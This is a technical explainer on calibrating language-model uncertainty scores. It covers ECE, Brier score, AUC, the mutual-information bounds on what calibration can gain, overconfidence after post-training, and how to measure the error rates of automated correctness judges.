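# Calibrating language-model uncertainty scores after training with few or noisy correctness labels

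## What a calibrated uncertainty score is

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and it answers a question by producing tokens one at a time. Its wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones. Uncertainty estimation tries to tell them apart by giving each answer a score, higher when the answer is more likely to be correct, so that users can decide which answers to check. A calibrated score can be read as a probability. If a calibrated system gives a hundred answers a score of 70%, about seventy of them are correct.

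Suppose someone asks a model "What is the capital of Australia?" and it answers "Sydney". An uncertainty method gives that answer a raw score, s, where higher means more confident. A judge, which may be a person, a string-matching rule or another language model, compares the answer with the truth and gives it a correctness label, C, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A collection of these pairs of s and C is a calibration set, which is used to fit a calibration map, a function that turns a raw score into a probability. The map should return the true correctness rate m(s), the share of answers with raw score s that are correct. Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) write this target as P(C = 1 | S) in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*. Because the map uses only s, two answers with the same raw score get the same probability,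 even if the questions are very different.

### Where raw scores come from

The scores in use fall into four families. Token-probability scores reuse the numbers that the model computes anyway while it writes. Sequence probability multiplies them, so an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 scores 0.68. Entropy takes in the whole distribution over possible next tokens, −Σ p log p at each step; it is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. (High entropy means doubt, so one flips its sign to get a raw score.)

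Self-assessment scores come from asking the model about its own answer. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to the token "true" when it is shown the question and the answer and asked whether the answer is correct. Stated confidence is a number the model writes, usually from 0 to 100.

Agreement scores require sampling several answers to the same question, with some randomness in the model's output. Semantic entropy is the entropy over those answers after grouping them by meaning. If the question is what the capital of Australia is, and seven of ten answers mean Canberra and three mean Sydney, the entropy is 0.61. If all ten mean Sydney, the entropy is 0, the most confident value possible, even though the answer is wrong.

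The last family uses internal activations, the vectors of numbers that pass from layer to layer inside the model. Chain-of-embedding scores, for example, measure how far and at what angle these vectors move between layers as the model answers. Researchers also train a small classifier, called a probe, on the same vectors to predict correctness. Unlike the other scores, a probe has already learned from correctness labels.

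Most of these scores are not the chance that an answer is correct, and some are not probabilities at all. Entropy, for example, has no value that means "certainly wrong". Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, call sampling-based scores scale-free for this reason. Such scores can rank answers well, but a value of 0.61 does not translate into a percentage. Sequence probability is the probability that the model produces this exact string, not that the answer is correct. A twenty-token answer in which each token has probability 0.95 gets a sequence probability of 0.36, while a one-token answer with the same per-token probability gets 0.95. Entropy has a related weakness, which Srey and colleagues illustrate with a model that adopts a mistaken concept early in its answer and then continues fluently, with almost the same entropy as a correct answer. P(True)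 and stated confidence are meant to give the chance that the answer is correct, but their accuracy has to be tested.

### Four measures, worked on ten answers

A set of probabilities is calibrated when, among the answers given probability p, a fraction p are correct. Discrimination is a separate property that describes how well the scores rank correct answers above wrong ones. Its usual measure is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a random correct answer scores above a random wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance level. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so applying a strictly increasing function to them leaves it unchanged.

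Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how far a set of predictions falls short of calibration. One sorts the n answers into K bins by predicted probability, then compares the average prediction in each bin, conf, with the share of its answers that are correct, acc:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|B_k|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_k) - \mathrm{conf}(B_k)\bigr|$$

where |B_k| is the number of answers in bin k.

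The Brier score is the average of (p − C)² over all answers. Log loss is the average of −log p for correct answers and −log(1 − p) for wrong ones, so it punishes a confident error very heavily. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that they are lowest on average when one reports the true probability. For the Brier score a line of algebra is enough to see it. If answers with a given score are correct at rate m, and the map reports p, the expected loss is

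$$m(1-p)^2 + (1-m)p^2 = (p-m)^2 + m(1-m)$$

and only p = m brings the first term to zero. The second term stays whatever one reports. It is small only when the score sorts answers into groups that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong, which is how discrimination enters the Brier score alongside calibration.

The ten answers below are invented. The "mapped" column applies p = 2s − 1.1 to the raw score s. The last column shows the base-rate predictor, which gives every answer a probability equal to the accuracy in the calibration set.

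| Answer | C | Raw score s | Mapped | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.60 |

Six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The raw score ranks the correct answer higher in 20 of them, so the AUC is 0.83. To compute the ECE, take two bins, below and above 0.5. All ten raw scores fall in the upper bin, where they average 0.85 against an accuracy of 0.60, so the ECE is 0.25. The map keeps the order of the answers, and therefore the AUC, but spreads them over both bins. The five in the upper bin average 0.80 and four are correct, while the five in the lower bin average 0.40 and two are correct.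 Each bin's average now equals its accuracy, so the ECE falls to zero. Answer 4 accounts for much of the raw column's loss on the other two measures. It is wrong but has a raw score of 0.94, which adds 0.88 to the sum of squares and 2.81 to the summed log loss, over a third of that column's total.

| | AUC | ECE | Brier | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.265 | 0.759 |
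| Mapped | 0.83 | 0 | 0.186 | 0.552 |
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.673 |

The base-rate predictor has a perfect ECE and is no help at all in deciding which answers to check. The raw score ranks well, yet on both proper scoring rules it does worse than the constant. ECE alone cannot separate a useful map from a useless one, and AUC alone cannot detect that every number in a column is too high. (Nor is the zero in the middle row worth much. I​t comes from a map chosen with the labels in view, and with ten bins, the more common choice, the mapped column's ECE jumps to 0.25 because each occupied bin then holds only two or three answers.)

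Real scores can also separate correct from incorrect answers well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. When Srey and colleagues scored answers by Ministral-3-8B, a small open model, to PopQA trivia questions, sequence probability had an AUC of 0.87 but an ECE of 0.48. On SciQ science questions, one chain-of-embedding score for Gemma-2-9B had an ECE of only 0.07 but an AUC of 0.49, about chance level.

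### How overconfident post-trained models are

Developers build a chat model by pre-training a base model on raw text, then post-training it on example conversations and human preferences to turn it into an assistant. The token probabilities of base models tend to be fairly well calibrated, but post-training makes their calibration worse. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured this effect on six open-weight models with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They tested each base model, then its post-trained version, first prompted as if it were the base model and then with its chat template, the markup that separates the user's text from the model's.

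| Model | Accuracy, base → chat | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained | ECE, with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% → 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% → 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% → 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% → 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% → 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

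Every model got more accurate and less calibrated. Post-training accounts for 13.1 points of the average rise in ECE and the template for another 2.7. These figures pool the probabilities of all four options, not just the chosen one, so they can't be compared with an ECE computed on final answers.

Post-training can also worsen calibration when the model is asked directly for its confidence. With P(True), the ECE of Gemma 3 27B rises from 0.04 as a base model to 0.32 as a chat model; with stated percentages, that of Llama 3.1 70B rises from 0.17 to 0.41. Part of the overconfidence depends on whether the answer appears to come from the user or the model. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues moved an identical answer from the user's message to the model's own, average confidence rose by 16 points for P(True) and 18 for stated percentages. Two teams that collect the same type of raw score with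 different prompts may therefore well need different calibration maps. To explain the overconfidence, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier findings that reward models, which score answers during post-training, give higher scores to confident responses whether or not they are correct.

For closed frontier models, public calibration measurements mostly cover stated confidence, and the results vary enormously with the questions. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, which uses 2,500 expert-written questions, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 34.4% accuracy with a calibration error of 46 points, GPT-5 Pro at 31.6% with 49, and Kimi K2.5 at 24.4% with 67. The most accurate entry reaches 54.8%, with an error of 39. The leaderboard uses a root-mean-square variant of ECE, which tends to be higher because it squares the gaps before averaging them. Question selection is a larger problem, because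 contributors could submit only questions that several frontier models had failed or had answered no better than chance. This selection makes even a well-calibrated model look overconfident, at least if it resembles the models used for filtering.

Claude Opus 4.6's calibration looks quite different on questions that were not filtered in this way. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked fifteen models 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. The questions ranged from mental simulation of falling marbles to the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid. Claude Opus 4.6 had an ECE of 0.069 and was, if anything, underconfident. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was more accurate (82.7% against 76.0%) but had the same Brier score, 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had an accuracy of 55.3% and an ECE of 0.344. One human volunteer with internet access had an ECE of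 0.053.

*ConfidenceBench* also reports that five of the fifteen models had worse Brier scores than a baseline of 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence each time. A fairer baseline is to state the model's own average accuracy, a, on every question, which scores a(1 − a). Of the five, Claude Opus 4.1 (0.191 against 0.220) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.227 against 0.239) beat this baseline, Gemini 2.5 Pro roughly matches it, and only Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite do worse.

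Models can be underconfident on easy questions. In April 2025 Scale ran OpenAI's o3 on GSM8K, a set of simple maths problems, and found it 96.7% accurate at an average stated confidence of 84%. Many models are overconfident on harder tasks, though to different degrees. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5 on filling gaps in proofs, and larger errors for every other model tested. The most extreme figure is in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models* (Ghosh and Panday, 2026), which reports an ECE of 0.726 for Kimi K2 at 23.3% accuracy. If Kimi K2 was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was about 96%.

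In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on 41 questions about a synthetic folder of financial documents, running each question three times per model. When the folder held only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a confidence of at least 90% for all 123 answers. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but 82.9% of the answers were correct. Claude Fable 5 gave a confidence of at least 90% for 97 answers. Its confidence on those answers averaged 94.5%, and 94.8% of them were correct.

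This is a small study by one author at a company, and its correctness labels were unreliable. The automatic grader rejected some correct answers because of their wording, such as "$8.4M" where the key had "$8.4 million". When irrelevant documents were mixed in, 72% of the answers marked wrong, from six laboratories' models, had a stated confidence of 80 or more. That share fell to about 50% under a provisional regrading, so confident errors remained, but a good part of the apparent overconfidence came from the grader's mistakes.

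Post-hoc calibration leaves the model unchanged and corrects its raw scores with a map fitted on labelled answers. Retraining changes the model's weights so that it produces better-calibrated scores. Jenane and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way with reinforcement learning, and its ECE fell from 42% to 7.2%.

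## Checking whether a score carries enough information to calibrate

*proxymate* (2026) proves that a strictly increasing calibration map cannot improve AUC, because it changes each answer's score but not the order of the answers. A map with flat stretches can change AUC because it gives some answers the same probability.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) includes a measured case. Platt scaling, a two-parameter S-shaped map, cut the calibration error of four off-the-shelf models by factors of 5.1 to 10.9. Across all seven models in the study, no AUC moved by more than 0.003. (It could move at all only because the study fitted separate maps for different parts of the data.)

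Separate maps can matter much more when one pools answers from several topics. A score may run high on one topic and low on another, so wrong answers from the first outrank right answers from the second. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) examined 239 comparisons in which one score had the higher AUC within every task. Pooling the tasks gave the other score the higher AUC in 66 comparisons. Fitting a strictly increasing map to each task removed all 66 reversals and left every within-task AUC unchanged. Computing AUC within each topic is therefore worthwhile before rejecting a score for its pooled AUC.

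If a score is unrelated to correctness, m(s) equals the overall accuracy at every s, and the best map always predicts that base rate. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives a small example of how much this can worsen the Brier score. Half of the cases have a 90% chance of a positive outcome and half have a 10% chance, but the score is the same for all of them. Reporting 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and has an expected Brier score of 0.25. A score that differed between the two halves could reach 0.09.

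### Mutual information and its bound on AUC

Mutual information, I, measures how much the score reveals about correctness. It is zero when the two are unrelated. Its meaning for calibration is easiest to see in log loss, where the results of Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give, for any map g,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{log loss}] = H(C) - I(C,S) + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(m(S)\,\|\,g(S))\bigr]$$

H(C) is the log loss of the base-rate predictor when it uses the true accuracy. The last term is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the reported probability g is from the true correctness rate m and is zero only when g = m. Calibration can remove only that term, so I is the most that any map of this score can gain over the base rate, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). In the ten-answer example above, the mapped scores gained 0.12 nats, using a map chosen with knowledge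 of the labels.

Srey and colleagues use mutual information to explain what they call proxy failure. Most uncertainty scores measure some aspect of the model's behaviour, such as how widely it spreads its next-token probabilities. They are proxies for correctness, and they stop separating right answers from wrong ones when that behaviour has little to do with the truth. If p is now the model's accuracy, the bound is

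$$\left|\mathrm{AUC} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{I(C,S)}{2p(1-p)}}$$

The proof compares the distribution of scores among correct answers, P₊, with the distribution among wrong answers, P₋. Their total variation distance, δ, is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same set of scores. AUC is the average, over correct answers, of the share of wrong answers that score lower. If the share were taken among other correct answers instead, the average would be exactly 1/2. The two shares differ by at most δ at any score, so AUC is within δ of 1/2.

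The other half of the proof shows that a large δ requires a lot of information. Let M = pP₊ + (1 − p)P₋ be the distribution of all scores together. Mutual information is the weighted average divergence of the two groups from this mixture, p·KL(P₊‖M) + (1 − p)·KL(P₋‖M). The total variation distance from M is (1 − p)δ for the correct answers and pδ for the wrong ones. Pinsker's inequality states that a divergence is at least twice the square of the corresponding distance, so

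$$I \ge 2p(1-p)^2\delta^2 + 2(1-p)p^2\delta^2 = 2p(1-p)\,\delta^2$$

Solving for δ gives the bound.

If a model is right half the time and its score carries 0.005 nats of information about correctness, AUC can differ from 0.5 by at most √(0.005/0.5) = 0.1, so it must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Even a perfect calibration map would lower the log loss only from 0.693 to 0.688. The AUC bound is fairly loose. If accuracy rises linearly from 41% for the lowest-scoring answers to 59% for the highest, the score carries about 0.005 nats, but its AUC is only 0.56. For a model with 90% accuracy, the same information allows a wider AUC range, from 0.33 to 0.67.

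The bound works in only one direction, so an AUC near 0.5 does not prove that a score is useless. Suppose the answers with the lowest and highest thirds of the scores are all wrong, and those with the middle third are all right. The AUC is exactly 0.5, yet a map that assigns a probability of 1 to the middle third and 0 to the rest is perfect. A plot of accuracy against score will show whether accuracy rises and then falls.

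### Right and wrong answers with identical entropy

Srey and colleagues also prove that entropy can carry no information about whether an answer is correct. For each question, their example model gives one of two answers, one right and one wrong, with probability 1/2 each. The two answers are identical up to some token, where they split, and every later token is certain. The entropy is log 2 at the split and zero everywhere else. Because the right and wrong answers have the same entropy at every step, no summary of those entropies can tell them apart.

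They then mix this artificial model with an arbitrary second model, which may be a real language model and has weight λ. The information in the entropy score is then at most h(λ) + λ log 2, where h(λ) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability λ. This bound can be made arbitrarily small, but only by making λ tiny. For a bound of 0.005 nats, the second model can supply only about one answer in 1,900. The argument also requires each answer's entropy to come from whichever model produced it. A genuine mixture has a single next-token distribution, and slight differences between the two answers could then reveal which one is wrong. The existence claim doesn't depend on the mixture, because the artificial model's entropy score carries zero information on its own.

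The construction shows that low entropy does not guarantee a correct answer, but it gives no reason to expect entropy to fail on a particular real model. *Reinforcement Inference* (2026) reports that on 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, DeepSeek-v3.2 had a mean entropy of 0.844 nats when it was right and 1.567 when it was wrong. These means do not determine an AUC, but they show that the entropies of right and wrong answers were far from identical.

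Uncertainty scores for generated code come closer to carrying too little information to calibrate. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) show two programs that CodeLlama wrote for the same task with similar mean token confidence. One compares every pair of elements in a list and passes the tests, while the other compares only neighbouring elements and fails. Across four small, older open code models and two benchmarks, the best of 17 uncertainty scores had an AUC between 0.60 and 0.70, and the best score was not always the same one.

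Rathnasuriya and Yang applied Platt scaling to CodeLlama's mean token confidence on MBPP+, a set of short programming tasks, and the Brier score fell from 0.459 to 0.248. Always predicting the model's 46% pass rate also gives a Brier score of 0.248. Calibration removed the overconfidence, but the calibrated scores barely distinguished correct programs from incorrect ones.

### One score on different models and datasets

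A score that works on one model may fail on another. The AUCs below, from Srey and colleagues, are for raw scores on PopQA. The researchers tested two chain-of-embedding scores, CoE-C and CoE-R.

| Raw score | Qwen3-4B | Ministral-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Entropy | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
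| P(True) | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Stated confidence | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| CoE-C | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.43 |

P(True) is the steadiest score here, but on SciQ its AUC for the same five models ranges from 0.48 to 0.63. Sequence probability instead varies more on PopQA (0.33 to 0.87) than on SciQ (0.70 to 0.82). A different way of dividing up uncertainty gives equally unstable results. On TriviaQA, *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) found that variation between random samples was the best predictor of errors for Llama 3 8B, with an AUC of 0.731, while sensitivity to the wording of the question was best for Gemma 3 27B, at 0.761. Because a good AUC in someone else's paper is weak evidence, the check has to use labelled answers from the model and the kind of question at hand.

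### Reversed signs

Several entries in the table are well below 0.5. An AUC of 0.18 means that wrong answers usually get the higher score, so the score still carries information about correctness. In the full results of Srey and colleagues, 32 of the 150 combinations of score, model and dataset have a raw AUC below 0.5.

The Truth AnChoring calibration map is a small neural network that can learn a decreasing curve. With CoE-C for Gemma-2-9B on PopQA, it raises AUC from 17.5 to 82.2 on a scale of 100. Reversing the sign of the raw score gives almost the same result, 100 − 17.5 = 82.5. For CoE-R, the gain from 18.54 to 81.46 is exactly what a reversal gives. In both cases, the map has learned whether high or low scores indicate correct answers. This is useful to know and requires labels, but the raw scores already separated correct answers from incorrect ones.

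Reversals also inflate average gains. Truth AnChoring raises AUC by an average of 5.5 points across ten scores for Ministral-3-8B on SciQ. CoE-R, another exact reversal, gains 30 points and semantic entropy gains 21, while the other eight scores gain an average of 0.4. Srey and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds and found the average gain statistically significant. The gain is therefore unlikely to be an accident of training, but a gain that came only from reversing a score's sign would also be significant.

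On SciQ with Llama-3.1-8B, a learned map raises the AUC of semantic entropy from 49.3 to 74.6. Reversing the score would give only 50.7, so this gain needs a different explanation. A map of one score can produce it only if accuracy both rises and falls as the score increases, as in the example of the three thirds. Learned maps can also fail to use information in the score. For Qwen3-4B on PopQA, the AUC of semantic entropy rises from 36.8 to 42.2, which is still worse than chance, although reversing the score would have given 63.2.

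An unnoticed reversal can do harm. BigCodeBench is a set of 1,140 Python tasks that rely heavily on software libraries, and CodeLlama solves 6.5% of them. The model's mean token confidence is 0.956 on the programs that fail and 0.943 on those that pass. When Rathnasuriya and Yang kept only the most confident quarter of its programs, none of those passed.

### Adding a second score

If the score itself lacks information, the remedy is another score. A second score, S₂, changes the total to

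$$I(C; S_1, S_2) = I(C; S_1) + I(C; S_2 \mid S_1)$$

The last term is the information S₂ adds about correctness once S₁ is known. It is never negative, but it is close to zero when the two scores rank the answers in the same way. In the code experiments, sequence probability and perplexity (a rescaled average of token log-probabilities) have the same AUC in all eight combinations of model and benchmark, so pairing them would probably add very little.

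Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, asked three open reasoning models to answer each question several times and state a confidence each time. They calculated the average stated confidence for the most common answer and the self-consistency, which is the share of samples that gave that answer. They then combined these two scores by taking their simple average, which required no correctness labels.

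| AUC | Stated confidence, 2 samples | Self-consistency, 2 samples | Combined, 2 samples | Stated confidence, 8 samples | Self-consistency, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.734 | 0.706 | 0.842 | 0.814 | 0.794 |
| Other sciences | 0.758 | 0.666 | 0.802 | 0.783 | 0.755 |
| Humanities | 0.704 | 0.633 | 0.749 | 0.726 | 0.713 |

Combining self-consistency with stated confidence over two samples works better than using either score alone with eight. This may be partly because self-consistency over two samples can only be 0.5 or 1, and stated confidence can rank answers that share the same value. The gain is largest in mathematics, but the combined score still reaches only 0.654 on law questions.

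A second model can supply information that repeated sampling cannot. If a model names Sydney as Australia's capital ten times out of ten, its agreement score is perfect, but another model may well answer Canberra. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that when a model's answers were consistent, other models disagreed more with its wrong answers than with its right ones. This difference was smaller when the model's answers were inconsistent.

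Srey and colleagues also saw AUC rise when they fed pairs of raw scores into one map. Their example of two scores that draw on different information is CoE-C and stated confidence. They leave open how best to combine the scores. An average of two calibrated probabilities is generally not calibrated, as Charpentier and Fernandes Machado point out, so it is safer to combine the scores first and then fit the map to the result.

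### Comparing scores once labels exist

When labels are available, raw ECE is a poor way to choose between scores, because a map fitted to the labels can correct most of it. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) shows how large this correction can be. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's internal activations in words. In this study, the other model had learned to keep one of 20 words secret, and the oracle had to name the word. The paper tests five confidence methods on four oracles, with 6,000 samples for each pairing. The results below are for the Qwen3-8B oracle.

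| Confidence method | AUC | ECE, raw | ECE after Platt scaling | ECE after Platt scaling, new words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring all 20 candidate words | 0.940 | 0.081 | 0.016 | 0.040 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.840 | 0.258 | 0.018 | 0.128 |
| Agreement over 20 samples | 0.829 | 0.067 | 0.024 | 0.094 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 0.812 | 0.423 | 0.026 | 0.152 |
| Written number from 0 to 100 | 0.516 | 0.579 | 0.009 | 0.219 |

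The written number has the worst raw ECE and, after Platt scaling on a random half of the samples, the best. It is almost the same for every answer, so the map turns it into something very close to the base-rate predictor. AUC still shows that it is nearly useless. By AUC, token probability is about as good as agreement over 20 samples, at a twentieth of the generation cost, although its raw ECE is almost four times as high. (Scoring the candidates also changes the answers, and raises accuracy from 41% to 65%, so that row is not a pure comparison of confidence methods.)

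For the last column, Torrielli and colleagues fitted the map on ten of the secret words and tested it on the other ten. The written number again does worst, because its map reflected little beyond the accuracy on the first ten words, and the other ten were harder.

On the Qwen3.6-27B oracle, the written number performs worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.404. Torrielli and colleagues also asked that oracle the same question with five fixed labels, from "very low" to "very high", and used the probability of "very high" as the score. That score had an AUC of 0.778.

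## Obtaining correctness labels and measuring their error rates

Software supplies most of the correctness labels in published work on uncertainty. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text, published between 2020 and March 2026 in the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics papers. Of these, 61 (91%) used an automated judge, and only 14 of the 61 (23%) compared it with human labels. The 61 seem to include seven papers whose judge Ilia and Aziz could not identify.

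### How each kind of judge goes wrong

Exact match labels an answer correct if it equals a reference answer after trivial clean-up, such as lowercasing. It rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects "The capital of Australia is Canberra" when the reference is "Canberra". The grader that rejected "$8.4M" in Sánchez's study made the same type of mistake. Fourteen of the surveyed papers used exact match or a looser version of it.

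Word-overlap judges, which 19 papers used, give partial credit and then apply a threshold. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order. Precision is that sequence's length divided by the answer's length, recall is its length divided by the reference's length, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. If the reference is one word, an n-word answer containing it has an F1 of 2/(n + 1). "The capital of Australia is Canberra" therefore gets 0.29 when the reference is "Canberra", and fails at 0.5, a common threshold in this literature. If the reference is the full sentence, a wrong answer can pass. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" shares five of its six words with the reference and gets 0.83. Using recall alone removes the penalty for length, but it accepts "Sydney or Canberra" when the reference is "Canberra".

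Embedding similarity converts both texts into vectors and measures the angle between them. It tolerates rewording, but a wrong answer on the right topic can be close to the reference, and it also needs a threshold. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, compared seven automated judges with human labels on 450 answers, using four annotators per answer. The best thresholds for ROUGE-L F1 and embedding similarity differed between tasks, and a poor threshold could give nearly every answer the same label. Ilia and Aziz found that, on TriviaQA answers from Llama-3.1-8B, ROUGE-L was one of the better judges with a threshold of 0.1 but a middling one with 0.3.

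A language-model judge reads the question, the references and the answer, then outputs true or false. This was the most common method in the survey, used in 26 papers, and it agreed best with people in the tests by Santilli and colleagues. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the judge's label can change with the prompt, the model or even a second run. If the same model supplies both the raw score and the label, one misunderstanding can make it confident in a wrong answer and also lead it to label that answer true.

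Human labels are the usual standard, but annotators also have to decide what counts as correct. Ilia and Aziz required an answer to contain one of the reference answers, counted refusals and nonsense as wrong, and ignored additional claims unless they were absurd, so an answer with the right name and a wrong date could count as correct. Two annotators following these rules had a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.88 on TriviaQA and 0.75 on deliberately ambiguous questions.

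### Error rates from answers labelled twice

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Let A be the judge's label and C the true label. Then a = P(A = 1 | C = 0) is the chance that the judge labels a wrong answer as correct, and b = P(A = 1 | C = 1) is the chance that it labels a correct answer as correct. The judge gap, b − a, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose labels are unrelated to the truth.

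The direct way to estimate the judge's error rates is to have a person label a random subset of the answers the judge has labelled. The counts below are invented.

| | Judge: correct | Judge: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: correct | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Person: wrong | 12 | 68 | 80 |

Here b = 108/120 = 0.90, with a 95% interval of 0.83 to 0.94, and a = 12/80 = 0.15, with an interval of 0.09 to 0.24. These are Wilson intervals, which are more reliable than those from the textbook formula when a rate is near 0 or 1. The gap b − a is 0.75, with an interval of 0.63 to 0.82.

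Single-number summaries can make this judge look better than it is. It labels 60% of the answers as correct, which matches the true accuracy because its two types of error cancel out. Its F1 against the person's labels is 0.90, although it accepts 15% of the wrong answers. F1 ignores the wrong answers that a judge correctly rejects, so it is a poor measure of a.

The intervals depend more on how many correct and wrong answers the subset contains than on its total size. If the model were 90% accurate, 200 answers would include only about 20 wrong ones. If the judge accepted 3 of those 20, a would still be 0.15, but its interval would run from 0.05 to 0.36. Checking mainly the answers the judge rejected can find more wrong ones, but it distorts both rates unless one weights each answer by the inverse of its probability of selection.

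The methods above assume that the human labeler makes no mistakes. Ilia and Aziz instead give each answer a probability of being correct and estimate it jointly with the judges' error rates in a Bayesian model. An answer starts at an average probability of 0.75 after one human vote of "correct" and 0.83 after two. The resulting intervals for each judge's error rates account for human mistakes. They found that their small samples were enough to separate good judges from bad ones.

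### Errors that depend on the score

If a judge errs at the same rates whatever the raw score s, the share of answers it labels correct at that score is

$$P(A=1 \mid s) = a + (b-a)\,m(s)$$

The true correctness rate m(s) is squeezed into the range from a to b, but it keeps its shape. This assumption is easy to break. Suppose one sorts the 200 answers above by score and splits them in half:

| | True accuracy | a | b | Judge's label rate | Rate if a and b were constant |
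|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper half of scores | 80% | 7/20 = 0.35 | 78/80 = 0.98 | 85% | 75% |
| Lower half of scores | 40% | 5/60 = 0.08 | 30/40 = 0.75 | 35% | 45% |

The two halves differ by 40 points in true accuracy. Constant error rates would shrink the measured difference to 30 points, making the score look less informative. This judge instead increases it to 50, because it tends to accept high-scoring answers and reject low-scoring ones. A map fitted to these labels would also overstate the difference, and the totals in the first table don't reveal the problem. Estimating a and b separately for high and low scores would check for it, but this requires a larger subset. With only 20 wrong answers in the upper half, the interval for a there runs from 0.18 to 0.57.

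Santilli and colleagues identified answer length as one cause of such errors. Sequence probability falls with every extra token, and ROUGE-L F1 falls with every extra word that is not in the reference. A long, correct answer therefore tends to get both a low probability and a label of "wrong", and the evaluation counts this as a correctly detected error. Across four datasets, four models and eight uncertainty methods, they also tried length alone as an uncertainty score. It was competitive with the other methods when correctness was judged by word overlap or embeddings, but came last when it was judged by a language model. Including answer length in any comparison of scores is an easy test for this problem.

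Errors unrelated to the score still affect AUC. If μ is the model's accuracy and q = a + (b − a)μ is the share of answers that the judge labels correct, then

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{judge}} - \tfrac12 = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)(b-a)}{q(1-q)}\left(\mathrm{AUC} - \tfrac12\right)$$

For the judge in the first table the factor is 0.75, so a true AUC of 0.80 appears as 0.725. Santilli and colleagues call the estimate unbiased in this case, but it is biased toward 0.5. Given enough answers, the scores still rank in the same order. Ielanskyi and colleagues give a simpler formula for labels that flip with probability p, AUC·(1 − 2p) + p, which agrees with the one above when half of the answers are correct. At other accuracies, the AUC can fall much further than the simpler formula predicts. At 90% accuracy, flipping a tenth of the labels lowers an AUC of 0.80 to 0.65, while the simpler formula gives 0.74.

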